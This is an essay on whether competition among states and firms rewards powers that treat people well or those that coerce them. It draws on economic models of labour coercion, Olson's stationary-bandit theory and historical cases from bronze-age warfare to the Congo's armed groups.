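# Does competition reward powers that treat people well or powers that coerce them?

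## What would it mean for competition to reward good treatment?

States, empires and large firms compete for territory, revenue, customers and skilled people. They all depend on people to work, fight and invent, but they treat those people very differently. According to a hopeful claim about history, powers that mistreat their people eventually lose to powers that treat them well. East Germany, which built a wall in 1961 to stop its workers leaving, became part of the richer and freer West Germany in 1990. But Britain became the leading naval power of the eighteenth century while its ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than any other country's.

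A power is any such competitor, and its strength is its overall military and economic capability. Its human components are the people whose work, fighting, taxes and ideas it uses. A power loses grain or steel if labourers stop work, territory if soldiers desert, and revenue and new machines if merchants and engineers emigrate. Good treatment means giving people a say, rights, safety and pay, on terms they would accept if they were free to leave. Coercion means using or threatening force to make people accept terms they would otherwise refuse.

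The argument that competition rewards good treatment starts from powers' dependence on the people they govern or employ. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and the social contract, argues that leaders cannot have an economy or an army without people, so people whose needs go unmet can remove their leaders, and a firm that underpays skilled staff loses them to other firms. In support, the essays observe that the richest states have the best-educated citizens and grant them the widest freedoms. That correlation alone does not show that freedom produces wealth, since wealth may also produce freedom. Dependence also gives powers a motive for coercion. A landowner who cannot attract enough labourers has a reason to raise wages, and an equally good reason to stop the labourers already on the estate from leaving.

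### How competition selects

Selection is the process by which some ways of organising a power spread because the powers that use them survive, grow or are copied more often. This can happen in three ways. A power can conquer its rivals, or the rivals can collapse, and the rivals' institutions disappear with them. A power can grow faster than the others, in population or output, until it makes up most of the world without fighting anyone. Or other powers can copy the way it is organised.

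All three appear in Hendrik Spruyt's account of the rise of the modern state, *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (1994). By the early fourteenth century, Europe had several new kinds of polity, all trying to profit from long-distance trade. Sovereign territorial states had one supreme authority and fixed borders. City-states had borders but often no clear internal hierarchy. City-leagues such as the Hanseatic League, which were loose confederations of trading towns, had neither. The city-based forms did very well at first, but territorial states had displaced them by about the middle of the seventeenth century.

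Spruyt's explanation is mostly about control over members. A king who had centralised jurisdiction could stop towns and lords from free riding and gradually standardise coinage, weights and measures. Trade became cheaper, and the more orderly economy went along with a greater capacity to wage war. A king could also commit the whole realm to an agreement, but often nobody could be sure that a league's negotiators spoke for every town, so rulers had good reason to prefer dealing with other sovereign states. Towns and merchants then went over to states or copied their institutions.

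Spruyt's account depends very little on whether ordinary people lived better under kings. Traders did want protection and moderate taxes, and Spruyt counts this among their reasons for backing one kind of ruler over another. But the winning form of rule prevailed because it could hold its members to a common policy. Spruyt also warns against reasoning backwards from the winner. He is explaining selection among forms that already existed, so the survivor need not be the best possible answer to what people wanted. A form can also spread without winning further contests on equal terms. In *War, Trade, and State Formation*, Spruyt adds that the sovereign state was transplanted from Europe to the rest of the world, under heavy external pressure and in much less time than it had taken in Europe.

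Imitation, too, often happens under threat. Allan Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave an unusually clear example on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan gathered its gunsmiths in one place, paid them not to make guns and let the skill lapse. This lasted roughly two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, cannon and a demand for trade. Japan had not been conquered, but its leaders could see what would happen if it stayed as it was, and after some fifteen years of upheaval a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

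Dafoe uses the term "vicarious selection" for this kind of foresight. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of learning from repeated crashes, and governments can likewise drop an institution before a war if they expect it would make them lose. Copying is weaker evidence of strength than conquest, though, because people also copy whoever has prestige.

### Strong, weak and conditional versions of the claim

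The strong version of the hopeful claim is that powers that mistreat people always lose in the end. Refuting it would take only one well-documented case of a coercive form of organisation that spread at the expense of gentler ones and then either lasted or ended for some reason other than competition. Evidence for it would have to show that powers that treated people better kept winning under many different technologies, including against rivals that started out just as large and rich.

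The weak version of the claim is that mistreating people puts a power at some competitive disadvantage, for example because it has to pay guards, people work carelessly or skilled workers leave. Comparisons between similar farms, armies or provinces can test this claim, which would be false if coerced people produced as much as free people at no extra expense. I expect few people would deny it outright. But coercion can also bring in labour below its market price, or soldiers who would never have volunteered, and a power that coerces people can still win if these gains outweigh the losses.

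On the conditional version, powers that mistreat people lose only under certain technologies and institutions. The best evidence for it would be a region where coercive powers won until a new weapon or crop arrived, and then started losing. If the same kind of power won whatever the technology, the conditional version would be wrong. But anyone can rescue it by choosing the conditions after seeing the result, so a defender has to name them beforehand. Spruyt makes the same complaint about transaction costs (the costs of arranging and enforcing agreements), which scholars have sometimes judged high or low according to which institution survived.

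The word "eventually" needs a time limit. States that treat people well also come to an end, so the fall of a coercive power a thousand years after its rise is hardly evidence of anything. Evidence on how long states last is useful only if it compares coercive states with others. A limit also matters because selection can be slow. Suppose a coercive power starts out twice as strong as its rival, and coercion slows its annual growth by half a percentage point. The rival needs about ln 2 / 0.005 ≈ 139 years to catch up. If coercion slows growth by only a tenth of a point, the rival needs nearly 700 years. In the meantime, the coercive power may conquer its rival, or a new technology may make coercion good for growth. So the weak version can hold for centuries without the strong version coming true. A reasonable limit is a few generations, or the time until the next major change in technology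 if that is shorter.

### The model of MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe gave the conditional version a more exact form in *Anarchy as Architect*, a paper in International Studies Quarterly (2024). "Anarchy" is the usual term in international relations for the absence of any authority above states. As The Intelligence Curse presents the model, the reasoning goes as follows:

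1. Each possible society is a point with two coordinates, the welfare of its people and its competitiveness against other societies.
2. The technology of the time determines which points people could build at all.
3. Competition removes the societies that are not competitive enough to survive war and rivalry with the others.
4. People can choose only among the societies that remain. Suppose, generously, that they choose the one with the highest welfare.
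5. A new technology adds points. Some of the new societies may be better to live in than any before, and some may be more competitive.

One way to write this down is to let *c\** be the highest competitiveness that anyone can reach and *δ* the amount by which a society can lag and still survive. The survivors are then the societies with competitiveness of at least *c\** − *δ*. Without competition, extra options could never lower the best welfare available, since people could ignore the new ones. With competition they can, because a new society may raise *c\** and push the old favourite below the cut-off. Invented numbers make this easier to see, with *δ* set at 1:

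| Society | Welfare | Competitiveness | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | before and after the new technology |
| B | 3 | 4 | before and after the new technology |
| C | 8 | 5 | only after |
| D | 2 | 9 | only after |

Before the new technology, the cut-off is 4, both A and B survive, and the best available welfare is 6. Afterwards, the cut-off is 8, only D survives, and welfare falls to 2, even though the technology also made C possible, which is better than anything people had before. If D had offered a welfare of 9 instead, the technology would have made people better off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence, quotes the three researchers' summary that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

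A lot depends on *δ*. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, observed that Tokugawa Japan could fall far behind because it was an island, and that it would have had much less freedom to do so on the Asian steppe. Wiblin also doubted that a nuclear-armed Britain with friendly neighbours plans its cities out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but thought that the fear of losing ground to an adversary still pushes governments to reform. He gave the example of Britain's local power stations, which suited the British preference for local democracy and lasted until the Second World War, when their cost became too great and the country moved towards a national grid.

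The model allows technologies that raise the survivors' welfare and technologies that lower it, without favouring either. Only history can settle how common each kind is. The Intelligence Curse holds that most technologies have raised welfare, but that the present link between competitiveness and freedom isn't guaranteed and AI may break it. A single number for welfare also doesn't show who enjoys it, which matters a good deal in the researchers' best-known example.

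### Bronze and iron weapons

Bronze weapons were highly effective, but bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have them. That elite dominated the battlefield, and power became centralised. Later advances in metallurgy made ironworking possible, which let a society arm a significant part of its population. Massed infantry replaced the chariot elite, and power spread out. According to The Intelligence Curse, MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe read the record as showing that economic inequality fell as well. In terms of the model, bronze made very unequal societies more competitive, while iron favoured societies that could send many people into battle.

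The conditional version predicts this sort of reversal, but the story is too simple. The palace kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean collapsed around 1200 BCE, before iron weapons were common there, so iron alone cannot explain their end. Assyria and Rome both fielded large infantry armies with iron weapons, and both deported or enslaved conquered peoples on a huge scale. A larger army may give its soldiers more bargaining power without helping the people they capture.

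War has also had mixed effects on economic inequality. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* (McCoy, Birch and colleagues, 2025) reaches this conclusion using archaeological data on the sizes of more than 39,000 homes. Weapons may explain part of the difference. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), a survey of research on hierarchy, links monarchy to military technology that favours looters, such as the use of horses. Gunpowder is harder to classify. A commenter on Broadstreet, a blog about historical political economy, suggested that firearms should in theory disperse power, while cannon should concentrate it because they cost so much.

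### Foragers and farmers

Farming displaced foraging across most of the inhabited world, and this may be the largest case in which a stronger form of society left many people worse off. Dafoe thinks the health and welfare of the median human probably fell in the period between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

In *Cultivation of Cereals by the First Farmers Was Not More Productive Than Foraging* (2011), the economist Samuel Bowles estimated the calories that an hour of labour yielded from wild species and from cereals grown with hand tools. He counted the work of storage and processing and allowed for the delay and risk of a harvest. The estimates are uncertain, but they do not fit the idea that farming spread because it produced more food for less work. Bowles suggested that it may have spread because it helped populations grow and made them stronger in war. Farming produces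 more food per hectare, so farmers can outnumber foragers on the same amount of land even if each farmer works longer for a meal.

The evidence on health comes mainly from skeletons. Many of the regional studies in *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), edited by Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos, found more signs of infection and poor nutrition among farmers than among the foragers before them. James Wood and colleagues objected in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992) that a disease needs time to mark a bone. More scars could therefore mean better survival, if farmers lived for years with infections that killed foragers too quickly to leave marks.

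Studies of height partly test whether health declined when people took up farming. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the measured heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to earlier foragers, people of the Neolithic, when farming began, were almost 4 centimetres shorter than expected. After adjusting for ancestry, the gap was under 3 centimetres and no longer statistically significant. Jay Stock and colleagues (2023) studied more regions and found that people in some had become shorter before farming began. In the Levant and China, where farming developed locally and slowly, height stayed stable. Health probably declined in parts of Europe, but it is doubtful that it declined everywhere people began to farm.

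Even where health did decline, crowding and a narrow diet could have caused it without any coercion. Farming is therefore better evidence for the model, in which competition can favour a society with lower welfare, than for the idea that coercion wins. Farming's connection with coercion came through the societies it later supported. The historian Ian Morris, on whose work The Intelligence Curse draws, argues that almost all of them tended towards rigid hierarchy and patriarchy, and that the incentives shifted only when industrial states needed educated workers and prosperous consumers. That shift came some ten thousand years after the first farmers, though a defender of the strong version could still count it as the eventual victory of good treatment.

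## When does force get more work out of people than pay?

For most of history, employers got most of their labour by coercion, and some still do. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2022 that 27.6 million people were in forced labour, and in 2024 that forced labour earned the people who run it about $236 billion a year. They would be unlikely to keep spending money on threats and guards if it gained them nothing. But coercion can profit the coercer while causing a large loss for everyone else, and people do some kinds of work badly under threat.

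### The employer's choice

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models the choice between pay and force with one employer and one worker, who has no savings. A successful job yields output worth *Px* (a quantity *x* sold at price *P*), and a failed one yields nothing. The worker's effort, *a*, is the chance of success. The burden of effort on the worker is *c*(*a*), and each further increase in effort adds more to it than the last. The employer sees only whether the job succeeded.

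The worker also has an outside option, worth *ū*, which is what a person would get by leaving the present employer or ruler. The employer can make it worse by investing in "guns", *g*, which stand for anything that makes refusal painful, including guards, confiscated identity papers and judges who side with the employer. A worker who refuses the job suffers *g* before getting away, and so ends up with *ū* − *g*. Guns cost the employer *ηχ*(*g*), where *χ* rises more and more steeply as *g* increases, and *η* is the general cost of coercion, which depends on law and technology. That general cost is low where the police return runaways and high where slavery is a crime.

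The employer chooses the guns, a wage *w* for success and a punishment *p* for failure. The best choice follows in four steps.

1. Success instead of failure is worth *w* + *p* to the worker, who therefore raises effort until a little more of it would cost that much: *w* + *p* = *c*′(*a*).
2. The employer has no reason to leave the worker better off than a refusal would: *aw* − (1 − *a*)*p* − *c*(*a*) = *ū* − *g*.
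3. Combining the two equations gives *w* = (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) + *c*(*a*) + *ū* − *g*. Each unit of guns lowers the wage by one unit.
4. The employer receives *Px* and pays *w* only if the job succeeds, but pays for the guns in any case. Putting in the wage from step 3, the expected profit is

*Pxa* − *a*(1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) − *ac*(*a*) − *aū* + *ag* − *ηχ*(*g*)

*Pxa* is the expected value of output. The next three terms are the wage bill the employer would face without guns, *ag* is the amount guns cut from that bill, and *ηχ*(*g*) is the guarding cost, which is what a coercer spends on watching people, preventing escape and punishing. The employer buys guns until the last unit saves as much as it costs, which happens when *χ*′(*g*) = *a*/*η*.

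Most of the results come from the term *ag*, which multiplies effort by guns. Guns save the employer money only when he would otherwise have had to pay a wage, which happens more often when the worker works hard. So an employer who wants more effort buys more guns. Guns also lower the wage needed to reward success, which makes it worth asking for more effort, so coercion always raises effort in this model.

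Coercion also always lowers total welfare, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky define as the sum of the employer's and the worker's welfare. Each unit of guns lowers the worker's welfare by a full unit, but the employer saves only *a* of a unit, since the wage is due only after success, and also has to pay for the guns. The rest of the worker's loss is a heavier punishment for failure, which benefits nobody. Extra effort cannot make up for this, because the employer could have asked for the same effort without guns and chose not to, since the wages for it would have exceeded the value of the output.

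### An example with numbers

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let the cost of effort be *c*(*a*) = ½[ln(1 − *a*)]² and let *χ*(*g*) = *g*²/2, so that the best amount of guns is *a*/*η*. Success is worth *Px* = 2 and the outside option is *ū* = 0. In the first column, guns are unavailable. The employer can still punish failure, but the worker would leave unless the pay made up for the punishment.

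| | No guns | Expensive guns (*η* = 2) | Cheap guns (*η* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Wage after success | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Punishment after failure | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1.39 |
| Expected value of output | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Guarding cost | 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Employer's profit | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Worker's welfare | 0 | −0.23 | −0.86 |
| Profit plus welfare | 0.55 | 0.37 | −0.12 |

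Cheap guns raise output by about 18% and profit by about 35%, but they turn a total gain of 0.55 into a loss. If estates compete, and the more profitable ones buy land from the others or others copy them, estates with cheap guns will spread even though the work they organise does more harm than good. Competition rewards the owner's profit, and a worker's suffering reduces that profit only if it raises wages or guarding costs, or makes the work worse.

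A market in slaves adds to this effect. The most productive employers can pay the most for a slave, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model they also use the most force, because a worker's success is worth more to them. With the price of output held fixed, trade therefore moves slaves to harsher employers, and a coerced worker would be better off with a less productive one.

It is less clear whether coercion makes a whole power stronger. In the example, output minus the guarding cost is 0.88 without guns, still about 0.88 with expensive guns, and 0.81 with cheap ones. Coercion leaves a state with more to spend if it can tax only landowners or relies on them to equip its army, but with less if it can tax wages as easily as profits. Other numbers would give a different balance, but a power can gain disposable wealth by coercing people while its economy as a whole gets poorer.

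Cheap guns leave the worker 0.86 worse off and the employer less than 0.2 better off, so both could gain if the worker paid the employer to give up the guns. But the worker has no savings to pay with, and an employer who took the money might keep the guns.

The model also leaves out competition between employers for workers, which is what protects people according to the hopeful claim. No worker free to choose would pick the employer in the right-hand column. Acemoglu and Wolitzky defend the omission as realistic for coerced work. Masters captured slaves or bought them, lords inherited serfs along with the land, and many of today's forced labourers took a job on false promises and then found they could not leave. Dependence on workers gives an employer a reason to treat them well only while exit (leaving one employer or ruler for another) is possible, and much of a coercer's spending goes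 toward preventing it.

### Can punishment be efficient?

Michael Chwe had reached a milder conclusion in *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (1990). In his model, too, the employer can hurt a worker who fails, but cannot change what the worker would get by refusing the job. So the job has to leave the worker at least as well off, on average, as the next best job would. Punishment can then be useful because a worker with no savings cannot pay a fine for bad work but can be threatened with pain. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that coercion in this model typically raises efficiency.

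The disagreement is over whether force is used on people who have already accepted the work or to make them accept it. Chwe's model might cover a sailor who freely signs on with a captain known for flogging, but it does not cover a captive in the hold. If coercion means making people accept terms they would otherwise refuse, Chwe's workers are harshly managed but not coerced. Chwe wrote that forcing someone to work means changing what they would get by refusing, and then assumed that the employer could not do this.

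Acemoglu and Wolitzky also looked for a useful role for guns in their own model. Guns could make workers easier to motivate by stopping them from running away after a job had failed but before they were punished. Total welfare still fell, as long as the employer could not hurt a late runaway more than an early one.

The argument that coercion makes people work harder relies heavily on the assumption that effort is hard to observe. If the employer could see effort directly, the worker would put in the same amount with or without coercion, and coercion would only lower pay. This matters for AI surveillance, which could make effort much easier to see.

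### Outside options and scarce workers

In the model, employers use less force on people who have somewhere better to go. A worker with a good outside option needs a higher wage, so the employer asks for less effort and pays the wage less often, which means each gun saves the employer less. If the outside option in the cheap-guns example rises from 0 to 0.3, the worker's welfare rises from −0.86 to about −0.52. Welfare rises by more than the outside option does because the employer also cuts back on guns.

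Other employers' guns matter as well. Someone who escapes may reach a free employer, who pays *ũ*, or fall into the hands of another coercer. If the chance of meeting another coercer is *γ* and employers use *G* guns on average, the outside option works out as

*ū* = *ũ* − *G* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*)

Each unit of guns in the rest of the economy lowers the outside option by one unit when *γ* = 0.5 and by four units when *γ* = 0.8. One estate's coercion therefore makes coercion more profitable for its neighbours. Harder work on all the estates has some of the opposite effect, because it increases the supply of their crop and lowers its price. A nearby city that takes in runaways reduces *γ* and raises *ũ*.

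A shortage of workers can increase or reduce coercion. It reduces output and raises prices, so each worker's effort is worth more and employers have more reason to use force. Evsey Domar's hypothesis that scarce labour leads to serfdom depends on an effect like this. But free employers also have to pay more when workers are scarce, which gives workers a better alternative to coerced labour and discourages coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that a shortage increases coercion only if it raises the price of output by more than it raises the value of that alternative. They add that a shortage also discourages coercion when employers have to pay for guards before they know how many workers they will catch, because more of that spending is wasted when there are fewer people to catch.

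So labour scarcity alone explains neither a rise nor a fall in coercion. A historian who cites it has to show, from crop prices and the wages of free workers, which effect was larger.

### Prosecuting workers in industrial Britain

Until 1875 a British worker who left a job before the contract ended was committing a crime. An Act of 1823 allowed magistrates to impose up to three months' hard labour, while an employer who broke the same contract normally faced only a civil claim. From the late 1850s to 1875, there were about 10,000 such prosecutions a year in England and Wales. Britain was then the most industrialised country in the world, and most of these workers had taken their jobs voluntarily.

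In *Coercive contract enforcement*, Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) used these prosecutions to test what happens when labour becomes more valuable. A boom should push up wages if workers can move freely, because employers bid for them, but it should lead to more prosecutions instead if employers can have workers arrested for leaving. They followed changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal, which local magistrates and workers could hardly have caused, and compared prosecutions in the places that produced these goods with prosecutions elsewhere. Booms in each of the three industries led to more prosecutions. This matches Acemoglu and Wolitzky's prediction that a higher price of output makes force worth more to employers.

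The second part of the test used the abolition of criminal penalties in 1875. Afterwards, wages rose more in counties that had prosecuted many workers than in those that had prosecuted few, and they also began to follow booms and slumps more closely. The penalties had apparently held wages down. This comparison is weaker than the one based on prices, because counties with many prosecutions also had different industries, so wages might have diverged anyway. Neither part measured output per worker, so the study supports the model's account of when employers use force but provides little evidence of how much more work they got by using it.

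Naidu and Yuchtman also offer a reading of the evidence that is closer to Chwe's. Because workers could not leave in a boom, their promise to stay was believable, and in return employers could keep wages steadier in bad years. On this reading, the workers were buying insurance and paid for it with lower average wages. Perhaps many would have agreed to such a bargain, but they had little say over the price or the hard labour.

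British employers lost this power through political pressure, not because foreign competitors with freer workers were beating them. Trade unions had campaigned against the law for years, and the Reform Act of 1867 had given the vote to many working men in the towns. A state can abolish a form of coercion that is still profitable for the people who use it if the people they coerce gain political power.

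Employers have also used the law to stop one another from competing for workers. After the American Civil War, southern states fined anyone who made an offer to a worker already under contract, an offence called enticement. Naidu (2010), in *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*, estimated that raising the fine by $13, or about 10%, made black sharecroppers 12% less likely to move. The increase lowered daily farm wages by only about a cent, but it also reduced the growth of black workers' pay with experience by 0.6% a year. Because the state punished rival offers, employers did not have to chase runaways. In the model's terms, taxpayers and courts supplied the guns, so each landowner could use more of them than he would have paid for himself.

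### Work that force does badly

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argues that where masters used force depended mainly on the type of work. Effort-intensive work, such as carrying ore, mostly needs exertion, which an overseer can check at a glance. Care-intensive work, such as pruning vines, also needs attention and goodwill, which are hard to check. Threats make workers anxious, which may make them carry ore faster but will probably make them prune worse. Resentful workers may also break things on purpose. Geography mattered too. Fenoaltea points out that slaves would have been harder to hold in the northern United States than in the South, because the North was more densely settled and closer to Canada.

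The silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, had both work that took mainly exertion and work that took skill. In the late colonial period the forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pick-men who cut it from the rock face were all free. Galleys fit this division less clearly, because the technically better way of arranging the rowers required skill as well as exertion, and some fleets used free crews.

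Fenoaltea compares farms by how much property careless or hostile workers could damage. He estimates that an American plantation slave in 1860 worked with about $200 worth of such property (including buildings, tools and animals), roughly a quarter of the price of an average slave. A slave in a Roman vineyard could tend about five iugera (a little over a hectare), and the improvements to that land had cost about five times the slave's price. Fenoaltea suggests that a vineyard owner might therefore have done better to hire outside gangs for the heavy digging, because whipping his own slaves into doing it would have lost him their goodwill for the rest of the year.

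The distinction is somewhat easy to adjust after the fact to fit how masters treated people. In the mines of the Colombian Chocó, masters freed slaves unusually often. The slaves there washed gold out of loose gravel, which Fenoaltea plausibly classes as care-intensive work. But to predict how masters will treat people, a researcher has to classify the work before looking at the treatment.

Roman slavery shows the same division between rewards and punishments, but the division has at least one other explanation. Dari-Mattiacci's *Slavery and Freedom* attributes it to how well the master can tell who has worked. When he can tell, threats cost him little, because he never has to punish slaves who comply. With complicated work he often guesses wrong. He then punishes people who did their best, and he has to make the punishments harsher for the threat to have any effect, which damages slaves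 he has paid to buy or train. At some point it becomes cheaper to reward success, even with freedom.

Fenoaltea and Dari-Mattiacci expect the same pattern in Rome, but their explanations imply different effects of closer monitoring. Fenoaltea's explanation is that fear itself makes people careless, so watching them more closely would not make force work much better. Dari-Mattiacci's is that masters punish by mistake, so a master who can see more would go back to using force. Dari-Mattiacci says explicitly that the worse a master can monitor a slave, the more he relies on rewards.

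Acemoglu and Wolitzky add a reason related to skills. In their model, a skill that makes a coerced worker more valuable only to the current employer leads to more coercion, so the worker is better off not learning it. The worker may even have a reason to sabotage the employer's equipment. Skills that would be useful after an escape are worth learning, because they improve what the worker could get by leaving. Employers have the opposite incentives, and coercion makes them more willing to pay for training that is useless elsewhere. So coercion does not reduce every kind of skill, but the employer has to teach much of what a free worker might have learned without being told to.

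A power's need for care-intensive work does not protect everyone under it. Some Roman masters rewarded trusted slaves so generously that a few, once freed, became richer than senators, but most slaves lived in misery. An employer can keep miners in chains even while rewarding clerks. If a power needs careful work from only a tenth of its people, that need gives it little reason to treat the rest well. Rewarding people also falls short of treating them well if they cannot leave.

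### Do better-treated employees produce more?

Researchers can measure work more closely in modern firms, though only among people who can quit. For *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (2023), Clément Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward asked about 1,800 telephone sales workers at British Telecom every week for six months how happy they were, and matched the answers to sales. Because good sales can also make people happy, they used changes in mood that came from the weather around each of the 11 call centres to estimate the effect of happiness on sales. Happier workers sold about 13% more, according to a figure Oxford University released in 2019. They made more calls per hour and turned more of them into sales, but didn't work longer hours.

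Selling by telephone is care-intensive, because sellers who sound bored lose customers and a supervisor can hear only some of the calls. The result therefore fits Fenoaltea's distinction. But the better mood came from sunshine, which cost the company nothing. The study shows that mood affects output, but not whether an employer who paid to improve mood would get the money back.

Experiments with pay suggest that bad treatment lowers output more than generosity raises it. *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (2013), by Sebastian Kube, Michel André Maréchal and Clemens Puppe, describes an experiment in which people hired for a few hours catalogued books for a German university library. They had expected €15 an hour. Those who learned on arrival that they would get €10 entered over 20% fewer books than those who got €15, while a third group, who got €20, worked no faster than those on €15. Because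 the job was so short, the workers had no career to protect and little to fear from the employer. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of goodwill, but a poor guide to what people do under threat.

Good treatment can also replace some guarding. For *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer and colleagues ran an experiment in call centres where employees raised money by telephone. Employees could cheat by reporting donations that nobody had promised, and the employer secretly varied how much of this it appeared to catch. A significant share of the staff cheated more when checks seemed to become rarer, but many others did not, and those who felt well treated tended to be among the latter. A firm with a well-treated staff could presumably spend less on checking, but it could not stop altogether, because some people took advantage wherever they could.

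Higher wages sometimes pay for themselves. In *The Payoffs of Higher Pay* (2020), Natalia Emanuel and Emma Harrington studied warehouse and call-centre staff at a large American retailer and found that an extra dollar of hourly pay raised productivity by more than a dollar. Moving boxes in a warehouse is closer to effort-intensive work than selling by telephone, so the benefit of higher pay is not confined to jobs that require being pleasant to customers. Better pay also made workers less likely to quit, which saves a firm the cost of finding and training replacements, though an employer who can have people arrested for leaving gets that saving without raising pay.

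## What limits how much a ruler takes from people?

Because the state supplied the magistrates, British employers could have workers arrested for leaving their jobs, until Parliament took that power away. A ruler who controls the state has nobody above him to take away his power. Yet most rulers have taken much less than everything their subjects had, and the best-known explanation does not assume they were kind.

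Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, argues that a ruler who expects to keep his territory gains by limiting what he takes from it. His example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but also fought the bandits who raided it. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he stole from them continuously and the bandits soon left. Olson explains that a roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit, and people who expect this produce very little. A settled bandit who keeps other thieves out will be collecting again next year, so he does better by taking only part of what people produce and letting them rely on keeping the rest.

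Olson says that such a ruler has an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in people's output that gives him a reason to leave them enough to keep producing. He also has a reason to keep order and build roads. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, which suggests that the argument promises little to the people he rules, since a rancher looks after cattle for his own gain.

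### The tax rate that suits the ruler

Suppose people produce *Y*(1 − *t*)ᵉ when the ruler takes a share *t* of their output. *Y* is what they would produce untaxed, and *e* measures how strongly output responds to the share they keep. If that share rises by 1%, output rises by about *e*%. Output can fall because people work less, hide their crops or leave, so *e* is larger where leaving is easy. The ruler's revenue is

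*R* = *tY*(1 − *t*)ᵉ

and its rate of change as *t* rises is *Y*(1 − *t*)ᵉ⁻¹[(1 − *t*) − *et*]. Revenue grows until 1 − *t* = *et*, so the best rate for the ruler is *t* = 1/(1 + *e*). With *Y* set at 1,000 and the results rounded, three values of *e* give:

| | People can leave (*e* = 3) | Leaving is hard (*e* = 1) | People are trapped (*e* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler's best tax rate | 25% | 50% | 80% |
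| Output | 422 | 500 | 669 |
| Ruler's revenue | 105 | 250 | 535 |
| What people keep | 316 | 250 | 134 |

The ruler in the right-hand column stops at 80% only because a higher rate would bring in less. This limit protects output, and it protects people's welfare only as far as output depends on their welfare. Trapped people produce more for this ruler than free people do, but keep less than half as much as free people keep. Some of the output missing from the left-hand column may now be produced by emigrants working for a rival. Closing the border would raise this ruler's revenue from 105 to 535, so he would profit from closing it if the guards cost less than 430.

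Olson's reasoning about roads implies that a power can extract heavily and still invest in becoming stronger. A ruler keeps spending on public works until the last dollar brings in only a dollar of tax. At a tax rate of 25%, that dollar has to add $4 to the country's income, but at 80% it only has to add $1.25. A ruler can tax people more if they can't leave. He therefore has a stronger reason to drain marshes and dig canals than a ruler who taxes less, unless the other ruler's good roads attract enough newcomers to make up the difference.

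Political rights can lower the tax rate even where nobody can leave. A majority that sets taxes also earns wages and profits, which shrink when taxes are high. With *e* = 1, an autocrat would choose a rate of 50%, a majority that earns a third of all income before tax would choose 25%, and a majority that earns half would take nothing. McGuire and Olson (1996) prove more generally in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that such a majority takes less for itself than an autocrat would. My arithmetic assumes that everybody faces the same tax rate, though, and a majority that can enslave a minority isn't limited in this way.

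It is also doubtful that rulers maximise revenue. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that settled rulers such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximisers. Mao seems the clearer case, because he had no serious rival inside China in 1958, yet his Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of the people whose work funded his state. Stalin's collective farms fit the model somewhat better, because they let the state collect more grain even while harvests were falling. Olson does allow for rulers who want armies and prestige, but a ruler who will sacrifice revenue for an ideology may take more than the revenue-maximising rate.

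### Rulers who expect to lose power

A ruler who expects to fall within the year cares only about how output responds within that year. The crops are already in the ground, so *e* is close to zero and his best tax rate is close to 100%. Olson argues that a ruler gains by seizing any asset that would yield less tax over his remaining time in power than it is worth now. If an orchard is worth $100 and yields $5 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last less than 20 years gains by seizing it (ignoring interest). He can promise not to, but no court can hold an absolute ruler to a promise, so people plant fewer orchards even under a ruler who means to keep his word. Olson thinks the risk of seizure by a ruler with little time left gave subjects one reason to be sincere when they wished their king a long life.

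*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) tests these ideas with yearly records of armed groups in 650 places in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2000 the price of coltan, a mineral used in electronics, jumped from $90 to $590 a kilogram. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, and armed groups responded by settling at the mines, where they taxed the output and provided protection. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose, groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money. There they sold work permits and collected poll taxes. The groups settled where there was something to tax, as Olson would expect. But households gained from a settled group only if it was a local militia or part of the Congolese army, even though groups from outside also had a stake in output.

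*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a settled group loses its future income. In 2009 the Congolese army drove the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group, out of villages it had been taxing. The rebels survived in the nearby forest, and the army was too weak to guard the villages. For the next four to five years, the rebels plundered the people they had taxed. A targeted village became 24 percentage points more likely to suffer a kidnapping in any year, and 18 points more likely to suffer rape.

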